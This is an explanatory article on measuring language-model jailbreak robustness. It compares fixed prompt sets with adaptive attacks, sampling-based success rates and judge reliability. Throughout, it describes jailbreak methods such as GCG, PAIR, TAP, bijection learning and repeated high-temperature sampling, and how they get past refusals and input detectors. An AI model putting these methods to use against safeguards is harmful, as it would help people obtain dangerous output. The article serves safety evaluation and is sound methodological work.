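# What fixed-protocol evaluations show about language-model safety metrics, and what only adaptive testing can show

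## Safety metrics, fixed protocols and adaptive attackers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write text that helps someone do harm, so developers train them to refuse requests for such text. People who build, buy or regulate a model usually judge how well this training worked by a safety metric, a number meant to measure how safe the model is. Most of these metrics come from fixed-protocol evaluations, in which testers choose the prompts, attacks, settings and scoring before they run the model and don't change them in response to what it does. For example, a developer might call a model robust because it refused all 300 known attack prompts that a tester had collected.

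An accurate count of refusals on a fixed set of prompts does not show that a model is robust. Robustness depends on how the model responds when someone is trying to break it, and a person who gets 300 refusals can read them and write different prompts. Known prompts were also found by working on earlier models, so developers have had the chance to train against them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports at most 0.2% confirmed success for campaigns of 50,000 static attack attempts, while a search that reacted to the models' answers did clearly better. According to the study, refusals should not be read as robustness, since much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under the reactive search came from declining to engage at all.

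### The numbers and who decides them

A behavioural rate is the share of a model's answers that are bad. If a model gives 27 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, the rate is 27%. An internal score is computed from the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), attention weights or gradients, and doesn't require a finished answer. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such a score in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They insert a short probe at a fixed place before the user's text and record the attention from the last position of the prompt to the probe. A small classifier then turns that attention pattern into a score between 0 and 1.

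Measuring a behavioural rate requires a judge, which is a person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a classifier model. A cruder judge is a rule that searches the answer for stock refusal phrases.

The standard behavioural rate under attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that the attack worked. The 27% above is an ASR from a test by Luo and colleagues. They put 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers, text meant to carry a request past the model's refusals, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 27 of them. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the name "attack success rate" obscures the fact that the denominator is goals. An attacker may make hundreds of attempts at a single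 goal, and the rule for counting them can change the ASR substantially.

The usual summary of an internal score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Luo and colleagues' score had an AUROC of 0.936 for telling harmful requests from benign ones, so the harmful request got the higher score in about 94 of 100 random pairs. On the wrapped harmful requests, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.220 for telling successful attacks from failed ones, so the successful attack usually got the lower score. The positive cases were harmful requests in the first test and successful attacks in the second.

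ASR and AUROC also measure different things when the score is used to filter inputs. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) evaluates a detector that blocks suspicious inputs before the model answers, and counts every blocked attempt as safe. ASR then measures the whole system at the threshold its operators picked, while AUROC measures how well the detector separates attacks from ordinary inputs across all thresholds. A detector with a good AUROC can still work badly for users if its threshold is badly chosen.

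### Access and adaptivity

What a tester can see is separate from whether the tester reacts to it. People often confuse the two, picturing a black-box test as weak and fixed, and a white-box test as a determined attacker with the weights on his own machine.

What the attacker can see belongs to the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on having one, since without it no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set out three levels of access:

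- White-box: the attacker has the architecture and the weights, can watch internal states and can compute gradients.
- Black-box with output probabilities: the attacker sends inputs and gets back the model's scores for the possible next tokens (the word fragments from which it builds text).
- Black-box with text only: the attacker sends inputs and reads what the model writes.

Safety tests differ in how much the tester adapts the attack to the defence. In the least adaptive tests, the tester replays a fixed set of prompts. In more adaptive tests, the tester runs a published attack algorithm unchanged. In the most adaptive tests, the tester studies the particular defence and builds an attack for it.

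Three attacks illustrate the middle step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to choose, token by token, a string to append to a harmful request. PAIR needs only text. A second language model acts as the attacker and repeatedly rewrites its attempt based on the target's replies (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026, *Adaptive Adversaries*). TAP does something similar with a branching tree of candidate attempts, dropping the poor branches.

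Every combination of access and adaptivity occurs in practice.

| What the tester sees | Fixed prompt set | Generic algorithm, run unchanged | Attack built for this defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Luo and colleagues freeze the prompts and read a score from the model's attention | GCG for 500 steps on one fixed configuration of Llama 2, a run that Chouldechova and colleagues analyse | Nasr and colleagues run a gradient attack against a model with its protective prompt in place |
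| Black-box with output probabilities | Luo and colleagues freeze the prompts and read how far the model's output scores lean towards refusal | ZOO, an image-classifier attack that estimates gradients from confidence values and that Carlini and colleagues recommend as a check | Nasr and colleagues feed a detector's confidence score back to the attacker after each try |
| Black-box with text only | The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite for tool-using agents | PAIR as published | Human red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) work on one named defence |

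The bottom row matters most for reading published claims, because a text-only test may replay old prompts or may have several hundred people take turns attacking one defence. Nasr and colleagues' test drew over 500 participants. In the top-left cell, Luo and colleagues could see everything inside the model, but they used this white-box access for measurement. Their prompts never changed, so the access did not help any attacker.

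Writers disagree about whether the attacks in the middle column are adaptive. Jain and colleagues use "adaptive" for any attacker who learns from the target during the test, which includes PAIR and TAP. Nasr and colleagues give GCG and TAP, run unmodified and on a small budget, as examples of evaluation that is *not* adaptive, because nobody has fitted the method to the defence. Both usages make sense, because a PAIR run adapts its prompts to the model's replies but uses the same method against every defence. An evaluator who writes "we tested against adaptive attacks" should say whether the attacks adapted to the model, the defence or both, since a defence that blocks the generic method may still fail against a tailored attack.

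Once published, a successful adaptive attack becomes a fixed prompt for later testers. Jain and colleagues replayed recorded attack sequences, which succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model the attacker had worked on and in 11.8% against other models. A low attack success rate on published prompts may therefore mainly reflect that the prompts were developed against other models. Fixed prompts can also become starting points for adaptive attacks. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) observes that benchmarks such as JailbreakBench and HarmfulQA implicitly assume an attacker who does not adapt, and then uses their prompts as seeds from which an optimiser searches for worse ones.

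### Average success and highest success

An estimand is the quantity that an estimate is meant to approximate. Fixed and adaptive tests both produce an attack success rate (ASR), but their estimands differ.

Write M for the model, g for a harmful goal drawn from some distribution D of goals, and J for the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a fixed protocol the tester picks a distribution Q of attacks before running M, and estimates

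F = the average of J(M, g, a), with g drawn from D and a drawn from Q.

An adaptive test is after a different quantity. Let S be the set of all strategies that the attacker's access and budget allow. A strategy is a complete plan for what to send next given everything seen so far, so it may depend on M: on the weights if the attacker has them, on the replies if not. The target is

W = the highest value, over all strategies s in S, of the average of J(M, g, s), with g drawn from D.

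F cannot exceed W when both use the same goals, judge, access and budget. Drawing attacks from Q, sending them and ignoring every reply is itself a strategy. It needs no more budget or access than the fixed protocol, so it belongs to S. W is the highest value any strategy in S achieves, so it is at least as large as this strategy's value, which is F.

F can be far lower than W. Suppose a test applies 50 attack templates to every goal, and the model always refuses 49 of them and always complies with the fiftieth. F is 2%, but W is 100% even at one attempt per goal, because an attacker can always use the fiftieth template. An attacker who doesn't know which template works will find it within 50 tries and can use it from then on. Attacks outside Q don't affect F but can still determine W. Learning from replies also matters in practice. With a cap of 15 attempts, Jain and colleagues' attacker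 succeeded in 13 of 36 trials when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and in 0 of 36 when it could not.

A "same budget" comparison counts the small effort of running a collection of 300 published prompts, but not the large effort other people put into finding them. An attacker who starts from nothing with five queries could well do worse than the collection. The inequality holds once the attacker may use the published prompts too, which is the realistic assumption because he can download them.

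Because of this inequality, a fixed test can by itself refute a claim of robustness, but it can't establish one. If a model fails on 27% of goals under a fixed protocol, the best strategy at that budget succeeds on at least 27%, apart from sampling and judging errors. If the model fails on none, F is near zero and W could be anything. Carlini and colleagues call surviving non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry from the defender's side, since a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to show only one that does.

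A tester can also estimate an average by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand cases, but sampling does not find a maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a single failure, so the system looks exactly like one that never fails. An adversary searching for the failure may find it quickly. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) illustrates this with image classifiers. Heavy simulated snow barely affects a classifier when the flakes are placed at random, but lighter snow does more damage when an optimiser places them.

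A measured adaptive result can still differ from W, because nobody can run every strategy in S. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish an image classifier's true adversarial risk from the risk measured against one chosen attacker. The true risk is the worst loss that an allowed change to each input could cause, averaged over inputs. The measured risk is never higher than the true risk, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attacker. One defence had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but 0% under their stronger attack, an obscurity of 75 points. A weak adaptive attack can even score below a fixed prompt set, which shows that the search was poor.

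More access only adds strategies to S, so white-box W cannot be lower than black-box W. If a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, the white-box search has failed. Athalye and colleagues saw this in an image defence called thermometer encoding. Its original evaluation had measured 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but adversarial images carried over from another model cut accuracy to 67%, and a redesigned white-box attack cut it to 30%.

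Researchers disagree about how large a budget to allow the attacker. Athalye and colleagues hold that artificially limiting the attacker's computation is meaningless, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise grant the attacker a great deal of computing power. By contrast, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that vulnerability means something in practice only relative to what attackers can and would spend, and it compares attacks at equal spend. The number of queries varies widely between attacks. Standard GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce one 20-token suffix, whereas the paper that introduced PAIR claims twenty queries in its title.

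*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) adds a general objection to worst-case measures. If a defence removes most of the harmful changes around every input but not all of them, its worst-case accuracy is zero, the same as with no defence. Similarly, training that raises the number of attempts needed to break a language model from five to five thousand would not change the maximum for an attacker with an unlimited budget. That seems a good reason to report W at several stated budgets. F does not measure the attacker's effort either, so the objection is not a reason to go back to it.

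Fixed protocols are still useful for comparison. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) specifies one reproducible pipeline, from experimental design to grading and reporting, because differences in method between evaluations can otherwise be mistaken for differences between systems. A tester who wants to know whether this month's model does worse than last month's on the same attacks needs to keep Q fixed.

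### History: image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers proposed many defences against these adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods for detecting the altered pictures. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks designed without knowledge of it, but attacks aimed at it succeeded every time, with pictures only about 10% more distorted. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018. They found that seven worked by denying the attacker useful gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then circumvented thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example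 Defenses*. These thirteen had faced more than fixed tests. By 2020 nearly all researchers proposing a defence tried adaptive attacks on it, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017, but they often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that each defence needs its own. Researchers working on language models largely dropped adaptive testing. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that most new defences were again being tested against fixed prompt sets or generic algorithms, and judged the practice worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade before.

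## Stating what the number is supposed to measure

An attack success rate of 40% could estimate F, W or something in between, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. It depends on the goals, attacks, number of attempts and judge that the tester chooses. The first step in an evaluation is therefore to write down the estimand.

Official guidance now also starts with defining what a test is for. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*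 (2026) presents a draft guide that likewise begins with defining objectives. Both documents are about automated benchmarks, and *Best Practice* excludes red-teaming. The advice matters at least as much for red-teaming, because a tester who picks the number of attempts after seeing the results can report a low or a high rate from the same run.

### From a count to a verdict

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tests two jailbreak methods on the same system and gets an ASR of 65% for the new one and 40% for the older one. The descriptive claim that the judge counted more successes for the new method in this test is true by arithmetic. A further, inferential claim is that the new method would also succeed more often on the wider population of goals that the tested ones represent. An evaluative claim is that the new method is better, or that a model that resists it is safer.

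They compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The researchers need a suitable sample and a statistical test to generalize to other patients. They also have to argue that three-year survival is the right measure before calling the treatment superior, since side effects and cost may matter too. If they had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, their conclusion would have been unsupported no matter how many patients they studied.

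Moving from description to inference adds uncertainty even when the estimand is a simple average. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the larger population of similar questions. Uncertainty is greater for generalized accuracy because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's comparison of language models on a science benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, a test can give strong evidence that model A refused more of its 300 prompts than model B did without giving strong evidence that model A refuses more prompts of that kind.

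A tester who is red-teaming only to find out whether a model can fail in some way needs one example of the failure and does not have to define an estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their argument. An estimand is necessary when the tester reports a rate and someone compares it with another rate.

### What the estimand contains

Chouldechova and colleagues make the threat model precise enough to define a probability, by giving it three parts:

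- The success criterion says exactly which responses count as undesirable for a given request.
- The distribution of goals, D in the earlier notation, says which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one gets.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether he can develop the attack on the target model itself.

The tester also needs a rule for combining the results of several attempts at the same goal. The estimand is then the probability that an attack on a goal drawn from D meets the success criterion under the stated conditions.

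A tester can't observe most of this directly, so a judge stands in for the success criterion and a finite list of prompts stands in for the distribution. Keeping the criterion separate from the judge makes it possible to identify the judge's mistakes. If a harmful answer is defined only as "whatever the classifier flags", the classifier can't be wrong. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable when it contains the word "hibiscus", a rule anyone could apply without error but that has nothing to do with safety. A more realistic worry is the common practice of treating every refusal as safe and every other answer as unsafe.

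They then set two requirements for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable, and that comparing them would support the claim someone wants to make. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its own estimand well. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival is not coherent, however carefully the hospital counts the deaths. A trial that compares three-year survival in both groups, but loses track of the patients who died in one of them, lacks measurement validity.

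### One response against 392

Their main example of incoherence compares two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation in 2023, reported an ASR of 0.89 for it and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. Generation Exploitation varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next token. For each goal, Huang and colleagues sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps per goal, generated one response with the final suffix and judged it.

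The scoring model had the same kind of training as the judge, so judging its pick is nearly the same as checking whether any of the 392 responses succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge search all the responses, the ASR was only modestly higher. The 0.89 is therefore roughly an estimate of the share of goals for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates the share for which a single response succeeds.

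Simple probability shows how much this matters. Suppose each response to a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and all K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If the model gives way once in a hundred responses (p = 0.01), the chance that every response fails with K = 392 is 0.99^392, or about 0.02. The goal therefore has about a 0.98 chance of counting as a success under the 392-response rule, compared with 0.01 under the one-response rule.

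| Chance of success per response | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, counting GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps works. This would equalise the number of judged responses but not the effort, since GCG's search takes far more than 392 queries.

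The formula holds for a single goal. An ASR over many goals is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K across the goals. Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a very different answer. For example, two models could each give harmful answers to 20% of single requests. Model A always complies with 20 goals out of 100 and never with the other 80, so its ASR is 20% at any number of attempts. Model B has a 20% chance of complying with every goal on each attempt, so its ASR is above 99.9% at 50 attempts.

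Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they reran Huang and colleagues' set-up with the same 100 prompts and 49 samples at every setting. On the 13B model, the single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, the setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. At higher temperatures many goals became less likely to succeed, but more goals went from practically no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes a large one over 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling and randomness together produced the high ASRs, and that the specific settings mattered little in themselves. This conclusion fits the 13B model better than the 7B model, whose single-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

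Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed by repetition alone. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) is a large comparison of jailbreak methods, and the version they examined covers 17 methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal. Its baseline attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 2 is 0.31, from one response to each unmodified prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, and counted a goal as achieved if any response succeeded. The ASR was 0.83. The best jailbreak in *JailbreakRadar* reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

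The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. If a judge sometimes flags harmless text, 50 attempts per goal also create 50 chances for a false positive. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust a 50-attempt ASR for a new jailbreak when nobody has reported the 50-attempt ASR for the plain request.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower ASR at a single attempt had the higher ASR at 15 attempts. Because running thousands of attempts may be impractical, they also propose a way to extrapolate from fewer. They assume that the chances of success on different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves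 between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, which they estimate from a small number of attempts per goal. For a large number of attempts N, the share of goals that the attack hasn't yet achieved shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). When α is small, many goals have a chance of success close to zero, so the ASR grows slowly. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. Each fitted curve applies only to a particular set of goals, attack, model and judge. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from the replies.

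Readers can't rely on a metric's name to know which rule applies. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several prompt templates works, while others use it for the ASR of the single best template across all goals. If each of two templates works on a different half of the goals, the first figure is 100% and the second is 50%. If the tester chose the best template using the same goals he reports, some of its success may be luck that won't carry over to new goals.

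### When the "harmful" prompts are harmless

Two ASRs with matching estimands can still be bad measurements, often because of the prompts used. *JailbreakRadar* uses 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. With no attack, the ASR ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model, and it reached 0.8 or more in some categories, including adult content. Rates this high could mean either that the models were very unsafe or that something was wrong with the prompts. Under adult content, Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. No reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering these requests.

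*JailbreakRadar* reported an ASR above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They checked the category's ten prompts against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would have been a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two. Many of the prompts are questions about whether the model *can* produce campaign material, without naming a campaign, and a natural answer is to ask for details. Llama 3 refused the one prompt where complying would clearly have broken the policy.

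The sorting is their own judgement about ten prompts, which is disputable. The policy forbids "facilitating" campaigning as well as doing it, so general advice on how to run a campaign with AI might count as a violation. But this affects only the size of the error. If every borderline prompt counts, a perfect judge could report an ASR of at most 80% in this category, and if none does, at most 10%. The 0.83 from the resampling experiment has the same weakness, since it comes from the same 160 prompts and some of its successes must be answers that a model may properly give.

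Faulty prompts also undermine comparisons between kinds of harm. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech might show that the model is weaker there, or only that the adult prompts were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two ASRs makes sense if both sets of prompts come from what users send, because the rates then describe how often the model misbehaves in real use.

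Running the same test on everything doesn't guarantee validity either. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures what it measured for the old version. Conversely, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French to measure the same thing in both.

### How often benchmarks say what they measure

Such gaps are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of the papers, 78.2% define what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers give evidence of construct validity, which means that the score measures the property it names. Just 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10%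 use complete real-world tasks. These percentages are rough, because when two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also consists mostly of capability benchmarks, and only 8.1% are about alignment.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined how the scores of 210 safety benchmarks relate to risk, which in safety engineering combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. Of these benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which measure how often a model passes or fails on prompts that somebody chose. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give principled grounds for the scale. Some 170 (81%) test only risks that their designers defined in advance, and 143 (68%) use single exchanges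 with no follow-up. Only 79 (38%) tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative trends.

One proposed way to get closer to risk is to multiply the share of requests in a category that a model doesn't refuse by that category's share of real queries. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 queries and hateful or toxic ones about 14 in 10,000. That gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful or toxic ones per 100,000 queries. The estimated exposure is about six times as high for hateful or toxic requests as for self-harm requests, although the failure rate is only about twice as high.

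They also convert one such estimate, a 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests, into a liability on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They multiply the rate by the frequency of attacks, the number of queries, the chance of a lawsuit and the typical damages. Only the 0.6% comes from the benchmark, and they offer the result only as an illustration.

These calculations apply to ordinary use. They are much less informative about a determined attacker, whose requests may hardly appear in the logs and who may need to succeed only once. An evaluator can reasonably choose to measure either safety in ordinary use or resistance to attack, but has to pick one, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

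### A claim form

A tester can fill in the form below before the run and publish it with the result. If a pilot run leads to a change, the tester should record what changed, why, and how it affected the results, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises for any protocol that evaluators refine as they go. Keeping every response and verdict is also useful, because a reader who has the verdict on each of 50 attempts can work out the ASR for any smaller number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the data that others had logged wasn't detailed enough to recalculate the ASRs.

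The entry for goals will probably be the hardest to fill in, because nobody has a list of real attackers' goals to sample from. A tester who can't say what population the goals represent should make claims only about the goals tested. For an internal score, the entry for the judge should also name the behaviour the score is supposed to predict. The example column describes the resampling experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat.

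| Entry | What to write down | Example | Claim the entry should support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, or the access point and date; any filters around the model | Llama 2 7B Chat | The result holds for this version, or for a whole product with its filters |
| Settings | System prompt, temperature, other decoding settings, maximum length of a response | Temperature 2.0 | The result holds for the settings users get, or for any settings an attacker can choose |
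| Goals | Where the list came from, how the tester selected it, and which rule each goal would break | 160 prompts in 16 policy categories, some of them harmless | The result covers these goals only, or a named population that they represent |
| Attacks | What the attacker can see, where the attacks came from, and whether they change with the model's replies or the defence | Unmodified prompts, with no use of earlier replies | The model resists these attacks, or any attacker with this access and budget |
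| Attempts | The number of attempts per goal and the rule for combining them | 50 responses; one success is enough | The model resists a single try, or this many tries |
| Judge | The success criterion in words, then the person, rule or model that applies it | A fine-tuned BERT classifier | The successes are harmful answers under the stated criterion, or merely answers that weren't refusals |
| Conclusion | One sentence that uses only the entries above | For 83% of these prompts, the classifier flagged at least one of 50 responses | A descriptive, inferential or evaluative claim; say which |

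## Running a fixed protocol and reading its result

A completed claim form is only useful if the tester follows it during the run. If an entry leaves a setting open, someone can raise or lower the result without changing the model. In studies from 2025 and 2026, varying these settings shifted results by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to 30 points or more.

### Settings that move the result

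The prompts need to keep the same format as well as the same content. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the share of safe answers on a social bias benchmark from 83.0% to 99.2%. It also raised the share of independent answers from 33.7% to 53.3% on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Most of the gap on the bias benchmark came from questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Models that could write freely said they couldn't tell, which counts as safe, but models that had to choose sometimes picked the biased option. Scores on a set of factual questions about AI changed by only 1 point, which suggests that the scoring wasn't simply more lenient towards open answers.

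The number of prompts limits how precise the result can be. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use as few as 40 or 50 of them without saying how they chose them. If an attack works on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

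Attacks have settings too, and papers often report only one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three instruction templates for the attacking model and one to three rounds of revision. The best of the nine combinations had an ASR of 69%, and the average was 39.7%. For 88 of the 100 prompts, at least one combination worked. They also tested bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. Over 36 combinations, the best ASR was 81% and the average was 15.9%, but for every prompt, at least one combination worked.

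Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the best, average and combined figures together. The average depends on which settings the tester includes, so adding ten useless settings would lower it without making the attack any weaker. The combined figure reflects more attempts by the attacker, so some of the gain may come from repetition rather than from the variety of settings.

Details of the software can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and changed one thing at a time. The ASR was 77% with Meta's recommended chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) and 85% with Hugging Face's default. Compressing the model's weights to 8 bits lowered the 77% to 71%. Leaving out the system message lowered the 77% to 47%, so a tester who forgot the message would have reported a much more robust model. Programming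 errors in an attack can also lower the ASR. On Llama 2, mishandling the invisible tokens for white space cut GCG's ASR by 28%.

Decoding settings change the verdicts on individual prompts more than they change the average. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different labels (refusal, partial answer or compliance) in different runs. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, labels differed between seeds for 5–12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable.

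The overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, where labels were generally least stable. Because a prompt's label can change from one response to the next, a tester who wants to list the prompts that get a model to comply needs several responses to each one. The instability matters less for an average over hundreds of prompts, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

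Many products wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that calls it several times or splits a task into parts. In a larger experiment, Gringras put six models through four safety benchmarks, with no scaffold and with three scaffolds, and collected 62,808 scored answers. Without a scaffold, 72.8% of answers were safe. The rate changed by less than a percentage point when the model reasoned in steps, or when a second copy criticised the first answer. It fell by 7.3 points under a map-reduce scaffold, which has the model split the question into parts and combine the partial answers.

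Much of this fall occurred because the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so the models were no longer taking the same test. Keeping the options recovered 40–89% of the loss. Results also varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 losing 15.6 points and Llama 4 gaining 0.9. The benchmarks cover bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests, so we can infer little about jailbreaks from the small effects of the other two scaffolds. The design is still worth copying because Gringras registered the hypotheses and a 2-point margin for "no meaningful difference" in advance, gave every question to every model under every scaffold, and published the deviations from the plan.

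Serving conditions had the smallest effect. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch can affect rounding enough to change a token even at temperature 0. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, tested whether this changes refusals. Automatic scoring flagged 63 possible changes across three small models, but a manual check confirmed only 17, or about 0.16% of the full set. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. Across 15 models, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39%, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

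Kadadekar then reran 55 unstable cases on the same hardware. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard software, and none changed with a setting that makes the calculation independent of the batch. Batching is therefore unlikely to explain a 10-point difference in ASR, but it could explain a single failure in a test with no other failures.

Changing the judge can change the result even when the responses stay the same. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected three models' responses to attacks from Garak, an open-source scanner that sends known attacks in bulk. Garak's own judges, which are mostly simple rules, and a language model both judged these responses. They disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. In those 22 categories, Garak's judges agreed with a second language model, used as the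 reference, 72% of the time, while the first language model agreed with it 89% of the time. The reference model can also be wrong, but it agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 responses.

Erez and colleagues report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the judge. They get this margin from the share of verdicts on which the judge and the reference disagree. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way, so the actual shift may be smaller.

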